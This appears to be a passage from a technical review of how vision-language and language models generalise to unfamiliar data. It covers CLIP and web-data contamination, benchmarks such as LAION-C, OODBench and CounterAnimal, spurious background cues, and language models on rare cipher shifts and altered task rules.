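Removing near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy by only a few points. Based on the trend among ImageNet-trained models, a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Near-copies therefore accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead over that expected score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features.

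They also pointed out a gap in the experiment. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the rule removed very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from those and what dogs look like from photographs. Closing the gap would require a classifier to find and remove every sketch, but they doubted that the boundary between sketches and other images was clear enough. For example, a photograph of a tattoo might or might not count as a sketch.

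### Removing a whole style

A year later, the same five researchers and two others built such a classifier (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets by hand, based on texture. Pictures with fine, realistic texture, mostly photographs, counted as natural. Sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages, pictures consisting mainly of text and other unclear cases were labelled "ambiguous".

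They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and kept 3,000 for choosing between them and 3,000 for a final test. They chose one classifier to find natural pictures and another to find renditions, and set each to 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the pictures it accepted were of the right kind. At that setting, the classifier for natural pictures found only 41% of them. The strict setting was sensible for this experiment because accepting drawings would undermine the result, while rejecting photographs would do little harm. From the 200 million pictures, they extracted LAION-Natural, with about 57 million, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million.

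The 98% figure is for the pictures used to set the threshold. On the final test pictures, the natural classifier's precision was 95%, so LAION-Natural probably still contains some renditions and mixed pictures. These would help a model on rendition tests, so the true effect of removing the style may be somewhat larger than measured.

The researchers also ran the classifiers on the 2023 training set from which they had removed near-copies of pictures in all six test sets combined. At least 6.4% of its 187 million pictures, or about 12 million, were renditions. The share before pruning was at least 7.9%, so most of the renditions remained. In ImageNet's training set, the share was at least 0.4%. Several test sets also contained pictures from the wrong domain, including at least 5% of those in ImageNet-R, so the researchers made cleaned versions of the tests.

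They then trained CLIP models of the same architecture on different sets of 57 million pictures. The accuracies below are averages over the cleaned tests, five of natural pictures and seven of renditions:

| Training set | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
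| LAION-Natural with 16 million pictures replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

The LAION-Natural model, trained without renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample, but 2.7 points more accurate on natural pictures. The third row is the most direct evidence that style matters. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural pictures by less than one point.

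More data of the same kind did not narrow the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural pictures stayed about 0.4 times as accurate as the one trained on a random sample. They expect the same at larger scales, but they tested only one fairly small architecture, ViT-B/32, and their largest training set was about a seventh the size of the one OpenAI used for CLIP.

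The results of 2023 and 2024 are compatible. CLIP does not need near-copies of a test sketch to label it, but it does need to have seen plenty of sketches or similar renditions. The 2024 paper's summary goes a little too far in saying that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". An accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, though a few leaked renditions may have contributed to it. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

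The paper contradicts itself on the best ratio of renditions to natural pictures in a training set. Its text recommends between 1:3 and 1:1, while a figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1. The two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

The experiment covers only one pair of styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of picture, but nobody has shown that the loss would be as large for thermal or sonar images, for example. Even so, CLIP's score on ImageNet-R is not evidence that it works on styles that seldom appear on the web.

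### Distortions that the web does not contain

If web data includes most ordinary styles and corruptions, testing models on unfamiliar pictures requires artificial distortions. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues invented six that are unlikely to occur online. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. They also showed 19 people distorted pictures in a laboratory, each picture for 2.5 seconds, and collected 11,400 answers.

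The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G, a large vision model, had the highest overall score of the models tested.

| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 42.8% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 43.6% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
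| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels | 71.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% | 70.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 34.3% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches from other pictures | 29.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.4% |
| All six | | 47.0% | 55.2% | 54.1% | 67.5% |

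Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2% overall. Both it and GPT-4o, which are from 2024, chose each picture's class from a written list of the 16 classes. EVA-G, like most of the other models, was trained further on ImageNet, so its score is not a zero-shot result. Even so, the comparison shows that models can match or beat people on pictures that neither has seen before. People did better than the models on mosaics and glitches, but much worse on pictures with uneven brightness or covered objects.

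Low accuracy on LAION-C does not by itself show how badly a model handles unfamiliar images, because Li and colleagues tuned the distortions so that at the highest strength either people or a standard vision model would have to guess. The scores are more useful for comparing models with each other and with people. The task is solvable in principle, since training a model on images with these distortions raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines.

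To show that the distortions are unusual, the researchers compared CLIP embeddings of the test images with those of LAION images. The statistical distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is further from web data, although the distance measure itself relies on CLIP.

Models and people also failed on different pictures. Their agreement was below 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same pictures. An evaluator therefore can't reliably tell by looking at distorted pictures which ones a model will get wrong. Some of the models' success may also come from the background. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models still name it correctly.

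### OODBench and the effect of selecting failures

OODBench tests whether models can tell if a certain object is in an ordinary photograph or street scene. Lin and colleagues selected its items using scores from two contrastive image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2. An object became a candidate if its score fell below 0.05, or if another object's name scored higher than the correct one, which is a zero-shot classification error.

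CLIP and BLIP-2 are therefore guaranteed to do poorly on the selected items. Other models are very likely to do poorly too, because most models have difficulty with objects that are small, blurred or half hidden, and some of the models that Lin and colleagues tested use CLIP's image encoder.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 pictures all come from the same distribution, and 200 are hard and 800 are easy. Every model gets 60% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones right, and the models make their mistakes independently. Two models act as filters, and a third is tested. The last column gives GPT-4o's real accuracy on the matching parts of OODBench.

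| Items | Number in the example | Third model's accuracy | GPT-4o on OODBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters right | 794 | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| One filter wrong | 172 | 75.5% | 73.4% |
| Both filters wrong | 34 | 62.1% | 65.1% |

The example contains no distribution shift, yet it produces nearly the same drop as GPT-4o's. The drop is therefore not evidence of a shift. The numbers in the example were chosen freely, so it does not prove that GPT-4o's drop has the same cause. But for models with undisclosed training data, Lin and colleagues use the drop to argue that the items are out-of-distribution, which is circular.

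Replacing the filters with two other models, GroupViT and LiT, changed accuracy by little more than two points at most, so the choice of filter hardly matters. The selection effect remains, because the new filters also pick out objects that are hard for image-text models.

OODBench can still suggest where to look for blind spots. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the objects present in the ordinary items, but only 71% of those in the items that both filters flagged. If many of the missed objects are, for example, small and near the edge of a street scene, evaluators can test the model on new pictures with objects like that.

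### Predicting accuracy from one picture per class

People who work with rare concepts often have no test set and can't inspect the training data. Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026), in *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?*, propose a cheap way to estimate how well a CLIP model will do before anyone pays for labels. It needs one labelled picture per class. For a picture of ekwang, a dish in their African Food dataset, it works as follows:

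1. A language model that accepts images, GPT-5-Nano, receives the picture and its label and writes a plausible caption.
2. A language model writes five false captions, which describe other classes in the dataset that look similar.
3. The CLIP model computes the similarity between the picture and each of these six captions. It does the same for six standard prompts, one with the correct class name and five with other names.
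4. A linear regression turns the twelve similarities into a prediction of zero-shot accuracy on the whole dataset.

The idea is that a model with a good grasp of a class should place the picture closer to the true caption than to the false ones. To fit the regression, Vorster and colleagues used 11 datasets on which they had already measured the model's accuracy. They then made predictions for five others:

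| Dataset | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Food | 38.2% | 41.2% | +3.0 |
| Beans (diseased and healthy leaves) | 39.8% | 26.1% | −13.7 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.3% | 84.9% | −4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 91.7% | 76.4% | −15.3 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 83.8% | 74.4% | −9.4 |

The probe's predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with true accuracy and a root mean squared error of 10.4 points. Always guessing the average of the five true values would give an error of about 24 points. Using only the standard prompts raised the probe's error to 15.0 points, and using only the generated captions raised it to 14.5. Generating the captions for African Food took less than 90 seconds and cost $0.006.

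But the correlation is based on only five datasets, so its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to almost 1. The true accuracies also fall into two groups, two near 40% and three above 80%, so a method that only separates easy datasets from hard ones would achieve a high correlation. The evidence on under-represented regions consists of two African datasets, with six and three classes. The prediction for Beans is below the 33% that random guessing would score with three equally common classes, and raising it to 33% would have halved its error.

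Vorster and colleagues tested only one CLIP model, a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, and a different model would probably need its own regression. The captions may also be a weak point, because if the language model has little information about ekwang, it may describe the dish badly or choose false captions that are too easy to reject.

At present the probe can help someone decide whether a model is plausible for a task, for example whether to expect 40% or 85% accuracy. It isn't precise enough to choose between two models that differ by five points. It predicts only the average accuracy over a dataset, not the accuracy on each class.

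## Backgrounds, ambiguous class names and other misleading cues

A model can also have a blind spot on a concept that is common in its pretraining data, if most pictures show that concept in the same setting. For example, web pictures of polar bears usually contain snow. CLIP's training strengthens any visual feature that helps match a picture with its caption, so the model may learn to rely on snow as a spurious cue for polar bears and do badly on a polar bear on grass.

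### Cues from the target dataset and cues from the web

An early explanation of CLIP's robustness held that a zero-shot model cannot exploit the correlations of a particular dataset, because it never trained on that dataset. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, ran an experiment that bears on this. They placed objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds. In the training pictures, each class had its own colour 80% of the time. In the shifted test, it appeared on other colours. These are the accuracies of OpenAI's CLIP with the ViT-B/16 architecture:

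| Use of the model | Same colours as in training | Other colours |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Trained further with CLIP's method | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Trained further as an ordinary classifier | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing among nine classes would score 11%, so the ordinary classifier had mostly learned to identify the colour. The zero-shot model lost only two points, as the early explanation predicts. But the researchers had paired colours and objects arbitrarily, so CLIP could not have learned the same pairs from the web.

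Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on every combination of bird and background, and accuracy on the worst combination was 83.6%. Cutting out each bird, enlarging it and placing it on plain grey raised that figure to 96.0%, but this method used the correct label to choose which part of the picture to cut out, which favours right answers. Without the label, the figure was 86.8%. The rise suggests that a zero-shot model can rely on a dataset's correlations if the web contains them too.

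Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that contrastive training does not prevent this. In their model, a picture and its caption share an object feature and a background feature. The correct class y is 1 or −1, and the background type a equals y with a probability p close to 1:

object ~ N(y, σ_o²), background ~ N(μa, σ_b²)

Here μ is the strength of the background feature, and σ_o and σ_b are the spreads, with σ_b smaller than σ_o. If μ is at least (σ_o² + 2)/2, and at least 1, then with enough training data the zero-shot error on pictures with the wrong background is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the normal cumulative function and

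κ = (σ_o² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ_o²)²σ_o² + (2μp − 1)²σ_b²)

With σ_o = 1, σ_b = 0.5, μ = 2 and p almost 1, κ is −0.4 and the error is at least 66%, which is worse than guessing between the two classes at random. The proof assumes linear encoders and a single background feature, so it doesn't show how much a real CLIP model relies on backgrounds.

### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a test set of real photographs, to measure that reliance. They downloaded recent animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and removed unclear ones by hand. They then labelled each photograph with one of 14 backgrounds, such as water, snow or grass.

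One CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, classified the photographs using all 1,000 ImageNet class names. The researchers kept a class if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group for that class, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. The final set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model used to form the groups recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

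Choosing the groups by one model's accuracy builds in a selection effect, as with OODBench. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. The last column gives the gap on those groups:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap in points | Gap when ResNet-50 chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
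| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The paper's best-known finding, that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal, reverses when an ImageNet model is used to choose the groups. Wang and colleagues attribute this to different spurious cues in the two kinds of training data. However, CLIP models that weren't used to choose the groups have about the same accuracy gaps between groups in both versions, so those gaps don't depend on using a CLIP model to select the photographs.

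Backgrounds on the web mostly fit the explanation. The researchers searched LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection, for each animal and looked at the top 100 results. In 36 of the 44 classes they list, the easy background was more common than the hard one. Some counts were tiny, and in several classes the hard background was more common. Bramblings, for example, appeared 17 times against the sky, their hard background, and nine times on grass.

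Larger CLIP models and models trained on carefully filtered data, such as DataComp, had smaller gaps. More data alone helped little. For ViT-B/16, increasing the training set from 400 million to two billion LAION images reduced the gap only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

### How much of the gap comes from the background

A vulture in a tree may also be smaller, further away or half hidden by branches. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore cut out and enlarged the animals in CounterAnimal in the same way as the birds. If the background explained the whole gap, removing it should have closed the gap, but for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 the gap fell only from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The researchers suggest that the animals in the easy group may be easier to recognise.

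Even the 6.5-point drop may not be due to the background alone, because enlarging the animals also reduced differences in their size. Rubinstein and colleagues report a smaller drop, from 17.0 to 15.2 points, for AlphaCLIP, a CLIP variant that also receives the animal's outline. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked for the source of each mistake CLIP made. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, blocks CLIP's access to one group at a time and measures how far the picture's similarity to the predicted class name falls. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly outside the object. For the remaining mistakes, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

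On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in those groups. Background mistakes therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Confusion between similar classes made up 60.4% of the mistakes on the dataset.

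This method probably underestimates the effect of backgrounds. Suppose CLIP relies on snow to tell a polar bear from another pale bear. It then mislabels a polar bear on grass, though it would have classified the same bear correctly on snow. The regions that support the wrong label are on the animal, so the method attributes the error to the object. Removing the background tests such cases more directly, and it reduced the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

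Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to separate the possible causes. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from a beach to a kitchen. They then made 11 more versions of each edited picture by changing the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation, or by cropping it. The full set has 396,000 pictures.

With new backgrounds, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.8 points from its accuracy on the original pictures. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. The table gives accuracy for three models, with the background-driven share of their mistakes in brackets:

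| Model | New background | New background and viewpoint | New background and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% (23.6%) | 28.5% (22.9%) | 24.2% (50.7%) |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% (17.1%) | 26.7% (16.7%) | 28.3% (30.1%) |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 65.2% (15.9%) | 36.7% (16.8%) | 39.3% (30.4%) |

In COVAR, changing the viewpoint roughly halved accuracy but did not increase the share of mistakes caused by the background. Shrinking the object did increase that share, presumably because the background then fills most of the picture. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the editing model, which can distort an object while moving it. COVAR is therefore better for comparing causes of error than for estimating error rates on real photographs. An evaluator who suspects a background cue can test for this by photographing the same object in several settings, at the same size and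 from the same angle.

### Ambiguous names and text in the picture

Class names can also cause errors in zero-shot classification. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and CLIP receives only the word. A compound name such as "Egyptian cat" can match pictures that fit only part of it. Text within a picture can also mislead CLIP, which learned from captions that often repeat such text. A photograph with a class name printed on it may score highly for that class, whatever else it shows.

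Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for such errors inside a CLIP ViT-B/16 model, instead of grouping its wrong answers automatically:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few simpler parts, split each picture's embedding into at most 64 active components from a stock of 30,000. A component might respond to feathers or to construction machinery.
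2. For each picture and class name, the researchers estimated how much each component contributed to the similarity y between them. The estimate is R = a · ∂y/∂a, where a is the component's activation. It approximates how far y would fall if the component were switched off.
3. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of R over about 200 real pictures of each ImageNet class.
4. Among pictures of other things that still scored highly for the class name, they flagged components with z = (R − μ)/σ above 3, then reviewed them by hand.

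A model component associated with machinery should contribute almost nothing when "crane" is matched with photographs of the bird. If it contributes a lot for a picture of a building site, its z-score is high and a reviewer can see why. The search found 232 cases: 76 words with several meanings, 78 compound names, 21 instances of text in the picture and 57 spurious correlations. These counts cover patterns on ImageNet and don't measure how often a user would encounter each one.

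Dreyer and colleagues compared text prompts with linear classifiers fitted to CLIP's image embeddings. They measured the probability that a real picture of the class scores higher than a misleading one, where random guessing would give 0.5. Text prompts did worse than linear classifiers on ambiguous names and written text, but better on spurious correlations. A linear classifier learns from labelled pictures, so it has no ambiguous word to interpret, but it can pick up whatever else the pictures of a class have in common.

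Better prompts solved only some of the problems. The table gives the change in that probability:

| Type of failure | Sentence templates | Fuller class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound names | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text in the picture | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

A user can often fix an ambiguous class name by writing a more specific one, but rewording the prompt did not help when pretraining had tied a misleading cue to the class.

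Fitting a classifier or including solved examples in a prompt can introduce new misleading cues. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a linear classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, to the embeddings of a medical CLIP model. The classifier treated a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers made the pictures redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. Adding random amounts of the "red" direction to the embeddings during training reduced this drop from 20.6 points to 5.1. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that, on ImageNet, CLIP's effective robustness on pictures with weak spurious cues dropped significantly after the researchers fitted a linear classifier to its frozen image encoder.

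### Choosing a model by the cues it relies on

If models rely on different cues, the best model for a task depends on how often each cue misleads there. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, turned this into a method for choosing among models that take images and text. It covers yes/no questions about whether an object is present. For each model f, it computes

score(f) = E_f + Σ_j R_fj · d_j

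E_f is model f's error on ordinary labelled questions. R_fj is its reliance on cue j, and d_j is the share of questions in the new setting where that cue is misleading. The method picks the model with the lowest score.

To measure reliance on the scene, the researchers erase an object from a labelled picture, such as the keyboard from a desk with a monitor and mouse, and ask the model whether a keyboard is present. As a control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Reliance is the error on the keyboard question minus the error on the control. The test needs 100 labelled pictures and does not require running any candidate model on the new data.

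A separate detector estimates d, the share of questions that are misleading. If it flags a share q of all questions, the corrected estimate is (q − f)/(s − f), where s is the share of misleading questions it catches and f is its false-alarm rate. For example, if q is 62%, s is 75% and f is 10%, then d is 80%. Each model's score is its ordinary error plus its reliance times d. Model A has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 0.4, while model B has 15% and 0.1. Their scores are 42% and 23%, so the method picks B. If d were 5%, the scores would be 12% and 15.5%, and the method would pick A.

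The reliance score predicted some failures well. On photographs with handwritten stickers that name an absent object, its rank correlation with the rise in wrong "yes" answers was 0.76 across 30 models, and 0.93 across nine that were not used to design the score. On another set of web pictures, a model's general tendency to answer "yes" predicted errors better than reliance did. Reliance on text in the picture was also a poor predictor of reliance on the scene, so a model that relies little on one cue still needs testing on the other.

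Mohammad and Younis compared choosing models by the score with choosing the model that has the lowest ordinary error. The two rules chose differently on 29 of 87 test sets, and the score's choice had the lower error on 27 of those. In preregistered tests made up mostly of misleading questions, using the score reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on new pictures from two collections, Objects365 and OpenImages. The researchers had also predicted a gain on a third collection, COCO, but found no clear one.

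The score is more reliable for choosing a model than for estimating that model's accuracy. As an estimate of the error rate, it was several times too high on COCO. The detector also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled items from the new kind of data. Choosing the model with the fewest errors on 650 labelled items, sampled the same way as the test set, came within 0.4 points of choosing by the score on Objects365 and OpenImages. On COCO, this simpler method did better than the score with only 100 labelled items. The score saves more work when the same labelled items can be reused for many test sets with different shares of misleading questions.

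The score also helps when models are confidently wrong. In tests where a pasted sentence denied that a visible object was there, misled models still had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures. Choosing a model by confidence gave an error more than 40 points above the best model's in the worst case, while choosing by the score kept the error within three points of the best model's.

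## Language models on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks

Language models do better on tasks that are common in their training data, just as image-text models do better on common concepts. A language model may follow a rule reliably in its usual form but fail when one detail changes, even if a person would find the new version no harder. A benchmark that contains only the usual form will not reveal this failure.

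### Why frequency matters when the rule stays the same

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "uvca". The decoding rule is the same for every shift, but some shifts are far more common in text. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimated that a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of 2.

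GPT-4 was asked to decode 100 ordinary English sentences at each of the 25 shifts of a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. The prompt named the shift and gave one example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% on a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are all common; 1 is the simplest illustration of the cipher, and Julius Caesar used 3. Difficulty can't explain the pattern, since counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three.

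McCoy and colleagues had predicted it from the way language models learn. Training adjusts the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, so a common task gives it more practice than a rare one. They also expected the probability of the answer to matter, for a reason that follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) · P(answer)

Only one answer fits a coded message, so P(input | answer) should be zero for all the others, and P(answer) should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are never exact, so several answers keep some probability, and P(answer) raises the odds of those that resemble common text. Suppose the hidden word is the nonsense word "staz", and the model's odds based on the letters alone are 20 to 1 for "staz" over "stay". If "stay" is 1,000 times as common in text, the combined odds are 50 to 1 for "stay". The formula describes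 the problem the model has to solve, but the network does not necessarily compute these terms separately.

On a shift cipher with a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable ones with scrambled words. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences, it got 21% of the ordinary ones and 11% of the improbable ones right. Its mistakes were often fluent sentences. For example, with a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

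### Rare variants and altered rules

McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps for GPT-4 on other pairs of tasks:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
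| Write in Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | 39% | Same rule, but with "-uv" | 13% |

They also had GPT-4 sort numbers, to check whether reverse order is harder in itself. In a large web corpus, ascending and descending order are about equally common, whereas alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

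Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, or chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models mostly did better than chance under the new rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones, and some fell from near-perfect accuracy to almost zero.

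A model might fail such a test because it ignored the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question for each task, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so ignoring the rule explains few of its failures.

Matching the difficulty was harder, because base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 are longer on average. Comparing the unusual bases with each other is more informative. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. If extra digits were the main problem, base 16 should have been the hardest.

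These scores come from models of early 2023 and are no guide to how well a model of 2026 adds in base 9.

### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

A model may score lower on a changed task because the task is harder, or because the model recalls familiar cases instead of applying a general rule. The second explanation, memorization, is often assumed. To tell the two apart, researchers need a set of task variants in which the rarer ones are not also the harder ones.

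*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers to separate the effect of a task's difficulty from that of its frequency. Moving each letter forward by one decodes a message with a shift of 25, so a shift of n takes min(n, 26 − n) steps per letter. This makes 13 the hardest shift, but it is also the most common. The researchers gave GPT-4 an example decoded one letter at a time and asked it to decode single words the same way. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, which is consistent with more steps leading to more mistakes. But accuracy jumped at 13, which difficulty cannot explain. A regression found that difficulty, frequency and the probability of the answer all had significant effects. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

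GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly and averaged 32% when it wrote out the steps. The gain disappeared when Prabhakar and colleagues had it print an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, so the written letters themselves were necessary. GPT-4 was nearly perfect when they posed the same task in numbers instead of letters, so it could do the required arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters.

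OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was trained to reason step by step before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested it on five of the earlier pairs of tasks, and the gaps almost vanished. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Some gaps returned on harder items. When all the words began with "i", it did worse at reverse sorting than at alphabetical sorting, and when the hidden sentence was improbable, it did worse with a shift of 12 than with 13. It also wrote much longer reasoning on rare ciphers and acronyms than on common ones, even where its accuracy was the same. Near-perfect scores on both versions can hide a remaining effect of frequency, so an evaluator can test harder items to look for one.

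McCoy and colleagues suggest running code as a possible remedy. A short program decodes shift ciphers equally well for every shift, so the model only has to write the program correctly and copy the message into it.

### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public benchmark of grade-school word problems, and models may have seen its questions in training. To test for this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, and also tried versions with an added remark that has no bearing on the answer:

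| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In 2024, GPT-4o already scored as well on the new versions as on the original questions. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered models' scores far more. In one problem about picking kiwis, models subtracted five kiwis because the text described them as smaller than average. But some of these questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a careful reader might also subtract the donations.

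Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. Accuracy stayed close to the original score when they changed only the names in the questions, and fell more when they changed the numbers. If the models had mainly memorized the wording of the questions, new names should have lowered accuracy too. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

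To check the arithmetic, they extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's answers. The model got 98.9% of the equations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. With four equations per problem, this small difference raises the chance of at least one mistake from 4.3% to 6.6%. If every such mistake makes the answer wrong, arithmetic accounts for about two of the model's eight lost points.

Chance also matters, because there are only 100 original questions. A model with a true accuracy of 87% could easily score anywhere from 80% to 94% on them. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models and fitted a regression to each model's answers:

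logit P(correct) = a_template + b · variant + c · γ

Here a_template lets each template have its own difficulty, and variant is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. The last term controls for the size of the numbers through γ, the sum of log₁₀(n) over the whole numbers n in the question. A question that contains 40 and 250 has a γ of 1.6 + 2.4 = 4.0. If b remains clearly negative, the new versions are harder for the model than the size of their numbers would predict.

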